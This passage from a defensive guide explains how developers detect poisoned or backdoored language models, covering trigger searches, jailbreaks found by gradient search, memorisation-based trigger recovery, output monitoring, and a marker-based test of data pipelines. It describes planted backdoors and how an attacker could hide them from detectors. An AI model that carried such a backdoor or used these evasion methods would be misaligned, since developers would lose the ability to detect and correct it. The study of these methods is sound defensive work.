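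With this many candidates, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 1% of harmless strings pass the test, searching a clean model produces 240 false alarms from 24,000 strings, or 5.76 million from 576 million pairs. In a poisoned model, the true trigger would be mixed in with about as many false alarms.

To judge a whole model, the developer needs the probability that at least one harmless candidate passes. If f is the false-alarm rate per candidate, m is the number of candidates, and the errors are independent, the probability is:

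P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per string, a rule that calls a model poisoned whenever the test flags any of 24,000 candidate strings would have a 91% chance of rejecting a clean model.

Some false alarms happen by chance. Suppose a clean model misbehaves at random on 20% of prompts, and the tester flags any string with a success rate of at least 30%, or 45 of 150 prompts. About 0.2% of harmless strings, or roughly 55 of the 24,000, would be flagged. Retesting the flagged strings on new prompts removes nearly all of these false alarms and takes little compute.

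Retesting doesn't remove strings that really do change the model's behaviour, because they would pass the second test too. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to drop its refusals, can work on a model that nobody has poisoned. Half of the random candidates got the 8-billion-parameter model to answer at least 53% of the harmful requests.

### Tokens that misfire without any poison

A vocabulary can also contain tokens that behave oddly because they rarely appeared in training. Developers normally build the vocabulary from a sample of text, then train the model on text they may have filtered differently. A username that occurs thousands of times in the sample can get its own token but almost never appear in the training text.

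Training adjusts the numbers that represent a token mainly when the token appears in the text. If a token rarely appears, it is under-trained and its numbers stay close to their random starting values, so the model may ignore it, confuse it with another word or produce nonsense. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked GPT-3 models to repeat it in 2023, the models produced unrelated words.

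A random sample of the vocabulary will include some under-trained tokens, about 120 in a sample of 24,000 if 0.5% of the vocabulary were under-trained. Some could look just like the backdoor in the 250-document experiment, where a rare string made the model output gibberish.

The tester can tell the two causes apart by using a clean control model. The control should have the same vocabulary and training procedure, so its under-trained tokens should misfire in much the same way. The tester runs the same search on both models and sets aside strings that affect both. Suppose 240 strings pass the test in the suspect model and 216 of them also pass in the control, leaving 24 to investigate. For the backdoors that worked well, Hughes and colleagues found no comparable outlier in the matched clean model.

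The control must not contain the same poison, so a team worried about its pretraining data needs a control pretrained without the suspect material.

A control also makes ordinary benchmarks more useful. In *ToxScreen*, most of the poisoned models' scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of their controls'. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points, falling in models trained to answer harmful requests and rising in models trained to write negatively. Ordinary fine-tuning can change benchmark scores too, so a shift like this justifies a closer look but doesn't establish poisoning.

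### Why gradient search found jailbreaks instead

Trying every string is wasteful, so Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a five-token string at the end of a harmful request and swaps tokens one at a time to make the reply "Sure, here is" more likely. The researchers allowed up to 300 rounds of swaps.

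None of the gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger. The strings they found were general jailbreaks, which score as well as the trigger because the search measures only whether the model complies. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token strings, and far more of them are likely to be jailbreaks than to contain the trigger. The gradients may not lead to the trigger either, since a string that is almost the trigger may have little effect.

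One variant also tried to suppress refusal inside the model, using a direction in its internal representation that corresponds to refusing, but it still found jailbreaks. A string that makes a model comply is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, even if it looks strange enough to be a trigger.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by the weights

Hughes and colleagues then looked for a difference between jailbreaks and planted triggers in how the weights produce the behaviour. They first measured B, the strength of refusal in the model's internal representation of a prompt. They then calculated how B responds to simultaneous small changes in the weights θ and the input x:

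M = ∂²B ÷ (∂θ ∂x)

M is a very large table of numbers, and its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing a refusal. The researchers compared σ₁ with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) ÷ σ₁(prompt without c)

If a trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal, σ₁ should fall and ρ should be well below 1. For the names that activated the Biden backdoor, ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22. Jailbreak strings mostly had higher values, even when they made the model comply just as often. Among candidates with a success rate of at least 30%, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

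This could shorten the list a developer has to check, but the cut-off needs more work. The paper gives 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which value would keep it on the list. The calculation also requires a measure of the behaviour inside the model, which is harder to obtain for a vague concern such as bias than for refusals.

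### Methods for defenders with other information

Three other methods avoid searching the whole vocabulary, and each requires different access. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) takes candidate triggers from text that the poisoned model has memorised. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun and colleagues) targets attacks with no special trigger word and compares a fine-tuned model with its original. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors outputs while people use the model.

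| Method | What the defender needs | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger from memorised text | The model's files | 41 of 47 poisoned models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing a model with its original | Token probabilities and answers from both models, and a list of possible tasks | The right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models | 1 of 30 clean models |
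| Monitoring outputs during use | The probability of each output token | On average, 94–99.8% of planted outputs | On average, 1.4–18.6% of clean inputs |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the attacks differed and the last row counts individual requests instead of models.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Fine-tuned models can often reproduce parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft gave each suspect model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model then wrote a user message, which was often a memorised training example. They repeated this with 510 sampling settings. Among the models they had trained to give one fixed reply, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

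Next, software collected the fragments that recurred across the outputs and cut them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It scored each candidate by inserting it before a few ordinary prompts:

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A lower score means the candidate behaves more like a trigger. A measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A was low for real triggers, which the model processed almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when a trigger narrows the range of likely replies. H also includes penalties for replies that stop early or repeat one token. D falls as the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The software then tested the ten best candidates on more prompts.

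The method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In most of the models it missed, either the extraction step didn't isolate the trigger or the scoring step left it out of the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The backdoor often activated without an exact match to the trigger. In the smallest model family, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while another family was less sensitive to partial triggers. Searching single tokens is therefore more promising than the number of two-token pairs suggests, at least for models that respond to part of a trigger. The team warns that an attacker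 could train a model to ignore inexact matches.

The experiments used some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although the method doesn't require it in principle. The researchers weighted the three parts of the score differently for insecure code, and detected that behaviour with a program that checks for security flaws. A defender who didn't know what behaviour to expect would need a more general test. The score would also work poorly for the gibberish backdoor, because random text has high entropy, which H would count against the right trigger.

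The larger limitation is that half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. In the earlier hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents, 250 poison samples are one document in 400,000. If a model reproduced its training documents in proportion to their number, 510 outputs would almost certainly contain no poison samples. Repeated strings are easier to memorise, so the real odds may be better, but the detection rate for pretraining poison would probably still be lower than in these fine-tuned models.

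*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model, only one related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger defined by subject and tone leaves much less for this method to find, though the test wasn't a full replication because it used one sampling setting instead of 510.

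Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the planted action and tried to find the circumstances that cause it. They looked for a change to the model's internal state that produced the action without any trigger, then compared that change with interpretable internal features. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking for the task that changed most

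Sun and colleagues search over kinds of request instead of strings. The earlier figure of 49 detections among 53 successful attacks came from a test that gave the detector the right task. Without that help, the detector has to choose from 141 tasks by measuring how differently the original and fine-tuned models predict the next token.

Both models read the same prompt and continuation. If p and q are their probabilities for the next token, and m is the average of the two, the difference is:

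JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric measure based on it. The method averages JS over the prompts for each task and passes the three tasks with the highest averages to the detector. The detector then searches for repeated words or phrases that the original model never uses.

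The right task was among the top three for 73 of the 108 poisoned models but ranked first for only 12, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. The complete method named the right task for 56 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded. It named a wrong task for one model.

False alarms accumulated as the detector checked more tasks. When the researchers ran it on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of 30 clean models, compared with one when they used a shortlist of the top three tasks. If errors were independent across tasks, a false-alarm rate of 0.85% per task would produce this result. The full search took about 31 times as much computing as the shortlist, yet it named the right task for fewer poisoned models (16, compared with 55 in the same run), because false alarms on other tasks often scored higher than the right one.

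The shortlist can also be too short to include the poisoned task. When the fine-tuning data covered 40 or 100 harmless tasks instead of 20, the method named the right task for at most two of 12 poisoned models, down from eight. Expanding the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, with no false alarms in that test. But in the main experiment, the method wrongly flagged three of eight clean models when it used a shortlist of ten. A team that fine-tunes on varied data should therefore choose the shortlist's length by testing on its own clean models.

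A team that can query both models can make this comparison without access to their weights. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens, plus the total for all others, worked about as well as the full set. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning could try to hide the changes by training the model to match the original on clean prompts while it learns the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained some models this way, backdoors that produced a negative tone could still reach high success rates, but the average rate for backdoors that made the model answer harmful requests fell from about 39% to 9%. Someone who only plants data can't add this constraint to the developer's training run.

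### Watching the output during use

*ConfGuard*, by Wang and colleagues, checks for signs that the model is producing a memorised reply, which can be done without knowing the trigger. Ordinary text usually has points where several next words are plausible, but a model that has learned a fixed reply may give nearly all the probability to one token at every step. *ConfGuard* stops the output when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

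Repetition in training explains the pattern. If 10% of 10,000 examples end with the same planted sentence and training makes three passes through the data, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times.

The researchers tested three models on three datasets. The main target was a planted command to download and run a program. Average detection ranged from 94% to 99.8%, and average false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.6%. In one combination of model, trigger and planted sentence, *ConfGuard* flagged 60% of clean inputs. The average time per reply rose only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, because the system already calculates the probabilities.

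Those results are for fixed sentences and a poison rate of 10%. On one dataset, detection was much weaker at low poison rates, because the model hadn't learned the sentence firmly enough. Rachapudi and colleagues also object that the method is impractical when one trigger has several possible outputs. A preference for one brand can be worded in many ways, so it may not produce a long run of near-certain tokens. The method would probably miss gibberish too, since a model that writes random text is uncertain at almost every step.

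False alarms matter more here than in a one-off search because the monitor checks every request. On general chat data, *ConfGuard* flagged about 5.3% of clean inputs to the Llama model. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would get about 53,000 false alarms. Blocking all those replies would annoy users. For an agent, the system could let ordinary text through and ask a person to approve only flagged commands before running them.

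## How to test an ingestion pipeline, step by step

Testing the pipeline is easier than searching a finished model for an unknown trigger, which takes a lot of computing and produces many false alarms. The team plants markers, which are harmless examples with a known trigger, so it knows what to look for. It can count how many markers get through each stage, then train small models to learn how many it takes to change a model's behaviour.

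The procedure below combines methods that researchers have tested separately with some untested additions. Graf and colleagues counted planted comments after each stage of a pipeline. In *Mithridates* (2023), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how much poisoned data it takes for a given training setup to produce a backdoor. Much of the advice on record-keeping comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

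| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. List the sources and who can write to each | Official guidance recommends tracking sources. The questions about access follow from published attacks. |
| 2. Check downloads against a recorded version | Carlini and colleagues tested this on image datasets, and official guidance recommends it. |
| 3. Plant markers and count the survivors | Graf and colleagues did this with comments. The image markers and the invented products are untested additions. |
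| 4. Train small models on rising numbers of markers | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this with classifiers, and Souly and colleagues with language models. |
| 5. Run fixed prompts on every new model | Hughes and colleagues support the comparison with a clean control. The choice of prompts is an untested addition. |
| 6. Respond to alarms | Guidance and experiments support individual parts, but not the whole sequence. |

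### Step 1: List the sources and who can write to each

The list should cover everything that changes the model's weights, including post-training data.

| Source | Who can change it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Whether visitors can post without an account |
| Lists of picture addresses | Whoever owns each domain on the day of the download | The picture's hash and the download date |
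| Wiki snapshots | Any editor, until the snapshot | How long corrections had to arrive |
| Examples from contractors or volunteers | Each contributor | The account, and how many examples it supplied |
| Users' ratings and conversations | Any user | The account and the date |

The last row is easy to overlook. NSA, CISA and FBI advise teams to protect user feedback as strictly as other training data, and to verify the model again whenever new data or feedback enters it.

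The team should repeat the test whenever a source or a filter changes, because a pipeline that passes in January can fail in June. The three real-world examples in NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) all involve systems that kept learning after their release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to poison Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to make it misclassify them.

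The agencies recommend keeping the records in a signed, append-only ledger. The ledger shows where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, so the team can find everything from an account or domain that later turns out to be malicious.

### Step 2: Check that the content matches its recorded version

When a publisher supplies hashes, the agencies advise discarding any file that doesn't match, although this also loses many pictures that were only resized.

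Crawled pages have no original version to compare with, but the team can hash each page when it arrives. The hash reveals any later tampering by an insider or an intruder, though it doesn't show that the page was clean on arrival. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend storing every permanent change, such as a cropped picture, as a new entry. At the start of a training run, the system should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

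For crawled pictures, the agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites. The rule would discard the many original photographs that appear on only one site. It also works poorly for text, because an outsider can post the same comment on thousands of pages without controlling any of them, so repeated text may be a sign of a campaign. A team should count agreement only between sources that different people control.

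### Step 3: Plant markers in a sealed copy

The sealed copy of the raw data has its own storage and passwords, and no connection that could write to the production data. It must contain the original HTML and image files, because text extraction is one of the stages being tested. The team should never post markers on live websites, where other developers' crawlers could collect them.

A string marker imitates a rare-string backdoor by pairing an invented string with a fixed, harmless reply, such as a sentence about a heron reading a timetable. Before planting the marker, the team searches the raw data to confirm that the string doesn't already occur.

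A product marker is a natural question and answer about an invented product, such as a "Quillibrant kettle" with a green lid. Graf and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words, a reasonable length for a comment. Inventing the product avoids false statements about a real company and lets the team control the local share of poison. For example, the team could plant 2,000 documents that describe the lid as blue and 100 that describe it as green, which imitates an attack on an ordinary subject.

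An image marker is a picture with the wrong caption, such as a teapot captioned as a lighthouse. The team should count surviving pictures and surviving captions separately, because a captioning model may replace the caption on a picture that the pipeline keeps. Image markers test the defence against simple mislabelling, but not whether the pipeline would catch a picture altered by Nightshade.

Markers should go in the places where, according to the list from step 1, an outsider could write. For comments, that means pages that already have comments, and for sites that an attacker might own, it means whole pages.

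Every marker also needs a matched clean item with the same length, layout and kind of location. For a string marker, this is the same text without the string, and for an image marker, the same picture with a correct caption. Without it, a team can't tell whether a filter detects poison or just discards short comments. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for example, only the comparison with real code showed that the code pipeline hardly distinguished faulty code from real code.

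### Recognising a marker after the pipeline has changed it

A text search finds markers only while their wording is intact. Graf and colleagues searched directly for trigger strings, used an automated pattern to find repeated text, and asked a language model whether a claim was still present.

A marker can also survive only partly. In the rewriting test, about two thirds of the documents kept the claim about a brand, but only 34.3% kept the question-and-answer form. The form may matter, as it did in the agent experiments, so a team that rewrites its data should record separately whether the trigger, the content and the form survived.

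The most reliable method is to give each document a number that stays with it through every stage, so the team can later retrieve and inspect what became of each document. Some pipelines drop or merge these numbers during deduplication, so the team should check for this before starting the test.

### How many markers to plant

Consider an invented test with 1,000 string markers and 1,000 matched clean items, each on a different page.

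| Stage | Markers left | Clean items left |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After text extraction | 720 | 715 |
| After rule-based filters | 205 | 220 |
| After the language filter | 100 | 120 |
| After the quality filter | 55 | 70 |

The markers' survival rate is 5.5%. If the team repeated the test on other pages, the result would vary by chance. For a survival rate r and n markers, an approximate 95% interval is:

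r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

With r = 0.055 and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 4% and 7%.

The clean items survived at a rate of 7.0%, which is 1.5 points higher than the rate for markers. That difference has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so it doesn't show that the filters remove markers more often. To detect a true difference of 1.5 points four times out of five, the team would need about 4,100 markers and as many clean items. A test of that size is still practical, because filtering text takes far less computing than training a model.

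The formula assumes that each marker survives or disappears independently of the others. Most filters judge a whole page, so ten markers on one page tend to survive or disappear together. A thousand markers on 100 pages could therefore provide little more information than 100 independent markers, and the interval would then run from about 1% to 10%. Putting only one marker on each page avoids this problem, though pages from the same website may still resemble one another.

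The team should report a separate rate for each kind of marker and each source. An average could hide a source that lets nearly everything through.

### Step 4: Find how many markers change a model

The survival rate doesn't show how much poison a model can absorb without effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed measuring this directly. They poison a training set at gradually increasing rates, train a model at each one, and record how often the backdoor works. The resistance point is the poison rate at which the success rate rises fastest. For simplicity, they also use the midpoint:

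midpoint = (lowest success rate + highest success rate) ÷ 2

Nobody can repeat this test for every possible attack, so the researchers chose one backdoor that should be easier to learn than any practical one: a random pattern that covers 5% of each poisoned input and always appears with the same label. They argue that a real attacker would have no reason to use such a large pattern, because it can fool even an unpoisoned classifier. If a model doesn't learn this backdoor from a given amount of poison, it shouldn't learn a subtler one from the same amount.

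The results fitted this argument. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, the resistance point for the easy backdoor was 0.006%, or three pictures. For four more realistic backdoors, it was 0.018% to 0.256%, or roughly 9 to 128 pictures. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million pictures, the easy backdoor's resistance point was only 0.004%, but that is about 51 pictures. A team should therefore report both the number of poison samples and their share of the dataset.

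Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then searched for training settings that made the backdoor harder to learn. Across five datasets, the best compromise between resistance and accuracy raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about tenfold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.

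The resistant settings also worked less well for rare legitimate material. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, these settings lowered accuracy on cats. A model that learns little from a few poison samples probably also learns little from a few correct examples. Training settings can make an attack harder, but a team that relies on them alone may make the model worse on uncommon subjects.

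### Adapting the measurement to language models

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested only classifiers, the largest with 109 million parameters. For a language model, the closest equivalent to their easy backdoor is the string marker. The team trains small models on the pipeline's output with 0, 50, 100, 250 and 500 surviving markers and keeps everything else the same. At a survival rate of 5.5%, the team needs to plant about 9,100 markers to get 500 survivors. Using survivors is better than adding fresh markers at the end, because the pipeline may have altered the survivors.

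Language models sometimes learn other triggers more easily than rare strings. In the agent experiments, ordinary file paths worked far more often. The team should test product markers as well as rare strings, and plan around whichever kind takes effect with the fewest poisoned examples.

Results also vary by chance, as the four runs that ranged from 23% to 99.7% showed, so each count needs at least three runs, or at least 15 for each kind of marker. Graf and colleagues report that their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips, while models of up to 260 million parameters needed only one server each.

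Planting several different strings in the same model would save time, but a team should first confirm that combined and separate runs give similar results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between random patterns in their classifiers, but Kim and Lee's six decoy triggers backfired in a language model.

The following results are invented. Each figure is the share of triggered prompts that produced the marker's fixed reply.

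| Surviving markers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 2% | 31% | 4% |
| 250 | 88% | 64% | 93% |
| 500 | 97% | 95% | 98% |

The highest average is about 97%, so the midpoint is about 48%, and the average passes it somewhere between 100 and 250 markers. For planning, the second run with 100 markers matters more, because a backdoor that works on 31% of prompts can do harm. A cautious team would therefore use 100 as its threshold. The single success in the row above the 100-marker row needs a repeat test.

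Combining this threshold with the survival rate gives an estimate of how much an outsider would have to place:

number to place = threshold ÷ survival rate

With a threshold of 100 and a survival rate of 5.5%, an attacker would need about 1,800 items, or between 1,450 and 2,450 given the interval on the survival rate. If better text extraction cut survival to 0.55%, the attacker would need about 18,000. A team can use the formula to compare possible improvements before implementing them.

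The threshold also helps a team set a quota for each contributor, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest as a way to limit poisoning. If no account may supply more than ten examples, an attacker needs at least ten accounts to supply 100, even if every example gets through the pipeline. These figures apply to the small models and markers in the test, so a team should leave a wide margin.

### Removing the markers and proving they are gone

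A team can avoid most of the clean-up by keeping the markers out of the production data. Before the test, it hashes every production file and signs the list of hashes. After the test, it hashes the files again. If every hash matches, the test hasn't changed any of those files.

Files that arrived during the test have no earlier hash, so the team has to search them for the markers' invented strings, product names, fixed replies and pictures. The team keeps a register of every marker's text, pictures, location and document number, separate from both copies of the data.

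The team should first try the search on the sealed copy, where it knows which markers are present. If the search finds only 990 of 1,000 markers there, it could miss about 1% in the production data too. The search is most likely to miss rewritten sentences and resized pictures, which the team can find more reliably by document number.

The team then deletes the sealed copy, backups, temporary files and small models. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend securely erasing a drive before reusing it, for example by overwriting it. The team also checks deduplication indexes and newly trained quality classifiers, since the test may have left traces of the markers in them.

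The team should keep the register, because later searches depend on it, but must not publish the exact strings. The next crawl could pick up a public list and bring the markers into the production data.

As a final check, the team can give each marker's trigger to the next production model. If the model gives the marker's fixed reply, that would prove the marker leaked into the training data. A normal answer is much weaker evidence that the marker was kept out, because the model may not have learned a marker that is still in its data.

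### Step 5: Run fixed prompts on every new model

Every new model should receive the same set of prompts, so that the team can compare versions. The set should include:

- ordinary requests, each with and without a rare string at the start or end
- requests that contain strings that have become much more frequent since the previous version of the data
- questions on sensitive subjects, such as medicines, elections, rival brands and named people

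A sudden rise in a string's frequency justifies testing it but is not enough to raise an alarm. A second set of prompts that changes each time keeps the test useful if the fixed set leaks into the training data.

The team compares the answers with those of the previous model and of a control model trained the same way but only on trusted sources. Most teams can't afford a full-sized control, but they can train two smaller models instead, one on all the data and one on the trusted part.

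| Compared with the previous model | Compared with the clean control | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | New material from untrusted sources |
| Different | Same | A change in the training method or the trusted sources |
| Same | Different | Older material from untrusted sources |
| Same | Same | No sign of a problem on these prompts |

A difference from the control can also have a harmless cause. A model trained only on trusted sources will have less information about many subjects, so its answers will differ.

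The results depend on how many prompts the team runs. If none of n independent trials shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 300 trials, this limit is about 1%. That may be acceptable if the poisoned output is only a strange turn of phrase, but an agent that encountered the trigger 10,000 times could still run a harmful command about 100 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The trials should use different prompts, because repeated attempts at one prompt aren't independent.

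Detecting small shifts in preference also takes large samples. In the earlier brand example, which used 200 prompts for each model, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. To detect a true 5-point difference 80% of the time, a team needs about 1,250 prompts for each model.

Some signs of tampering, such as the shifts on TruthfulQA, can be detected without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues also argue that it is abnormal for a model to abandon its refusals in response to many unrelated strings. A developer has good reason to hold back such a model whether or not anyone poisoned it.

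### Step 6: Set alarm rules before the results arrive

The team should set the rules for what counts as an alarm before it sees the results, because afterwards it can easily explain away an unwelcome result. The rules should include a repeat test on new prompts, which removes most of the alarms that arise by chance.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A file doesn't match its recorded hash | Discard it and check the rest of that domain |
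| The training database fails its certificate check | Stop the run and audit the database |
| One group of prompts gives unusual answers | Repeat the test with new prompts |
| The unusual answers persist, and the control doesn't give them | Hold the release and trace the source |
| A production model gives a marker's fixed reply | Search the production data for leaked markers |

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, abrupt changes suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest data drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate. Prompt-specific poisoning leaves overall performance almost unchanged, so a team has to apply this rule to individual subjects. An abrupt change may still have an innocent cause, such as a product recall that quickly changes what people write about a brand.

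To trace the source, the team can search the documents for the affected subject and use the ledger to see what the matches have in common. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an observed failure back to the training examples that caused it. The team can test its conclusion by training two small models, one with the suspected source and one without. If only the first misbehaves in repeated runs, the source is very likely the cause.

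The team should quarantine the suspected material so that no training run can use it but investigators can still read it. Deleting the material would destroy evidence, and the team couldn't restore it after a false alarm.

### How far back to retrain

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Going back to one is simple if the poison came from a source added late in training, such as a batch of post-training examples. The team returns to the last checkpoint before that batch and resumes training without it.

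Poison spread at random through pretraining is much harder to undo. With k poison samples, the first appears on average after 1/(k + 1) of the run. For 250 samples that is about 0.4%, so a checkpoint saved before the first one has had almost no training.

A later checkpoint may be an acceptable compromise. After 20% of training, the model would have seen about 50 of the 250 samples. In the gibberish experiment, 100 samples produced no visible backdoor, so resuming training from that checkpoint without the other 200 might work. But the experiment didn't test such a rollback, and the team would have to check the new model as carefully as the old one. To choose a checkpoint, the team needs a record of which documents the model saw in which batch.

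Repairing the finished model works poorly, though it would be cheaper. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of the network, on their poisoned models. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers, two basic components of a language model, cut the success rate of backdoors that override refusals from about 21% to 10% and 7% respectively, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. For backdoors that produce a negative tone, some kinds of 90% pruning raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

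### What a pass does not show

A passing result applies only to the kinds of marker the team planted. An attacker may use a design that nobody on the team thought of, and can adjust it after seeing which filters a developer uses. No test can rule out every design because, according to research cited by NIST, a backdoor is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

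Triggers that a model infers are particularly hard to cover because the training examples don't state the condition, so there may be no single planted item to count. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on the model's awareness of its situation rather than on particular words. Neither their experiments nor the markers described here include such triggers.

Some effects may also appear only in larger models. In the agent experiments, a team that tested only the smallest model might have dismissed the rare-string trigger. Running the marker test at three or more model sizes would show whether the threshold falls as models grow, but extrapolating to a much larger model would still be a guess.

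Tests on small base models can also miss behaviours that emerge in post-training. The team can reduce this risk by giving each test model a short version of the usual post-training and running the prompts before and after it.

### What official guidance asks for

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint information sheet. The sheet creates no legal duty and is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI, not the companies that train the largest models.

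The sheet is strongest on protecting data from tampering after collection and less specific about data that is already poisoned when collected. NSA, CISA and FBI call filtering at web scale a best-effort task and say that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical. They would like developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. Survival rates for markers, with matched clean items and margins of error, would be suitable evidence. The agencies think organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly should avoid it until there are better ways of establishing trust.

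The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison if there are few poison samples. This should help against attacks on ordinary subjects, but much less against attacks that use a rare string.

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but does not prescribe a test. It lists access controls, data sanitisation, and records of origin and integrity as ways to reduce the risk of targeted poisoning. It describes sanitisation as most effective when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less effective against stealthy attacks. It also mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model but may reduce accuracy.

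Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, including data poisoning. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 15(5) doesn't specify a test, so each provider has to choose measures that suit its system and risks.
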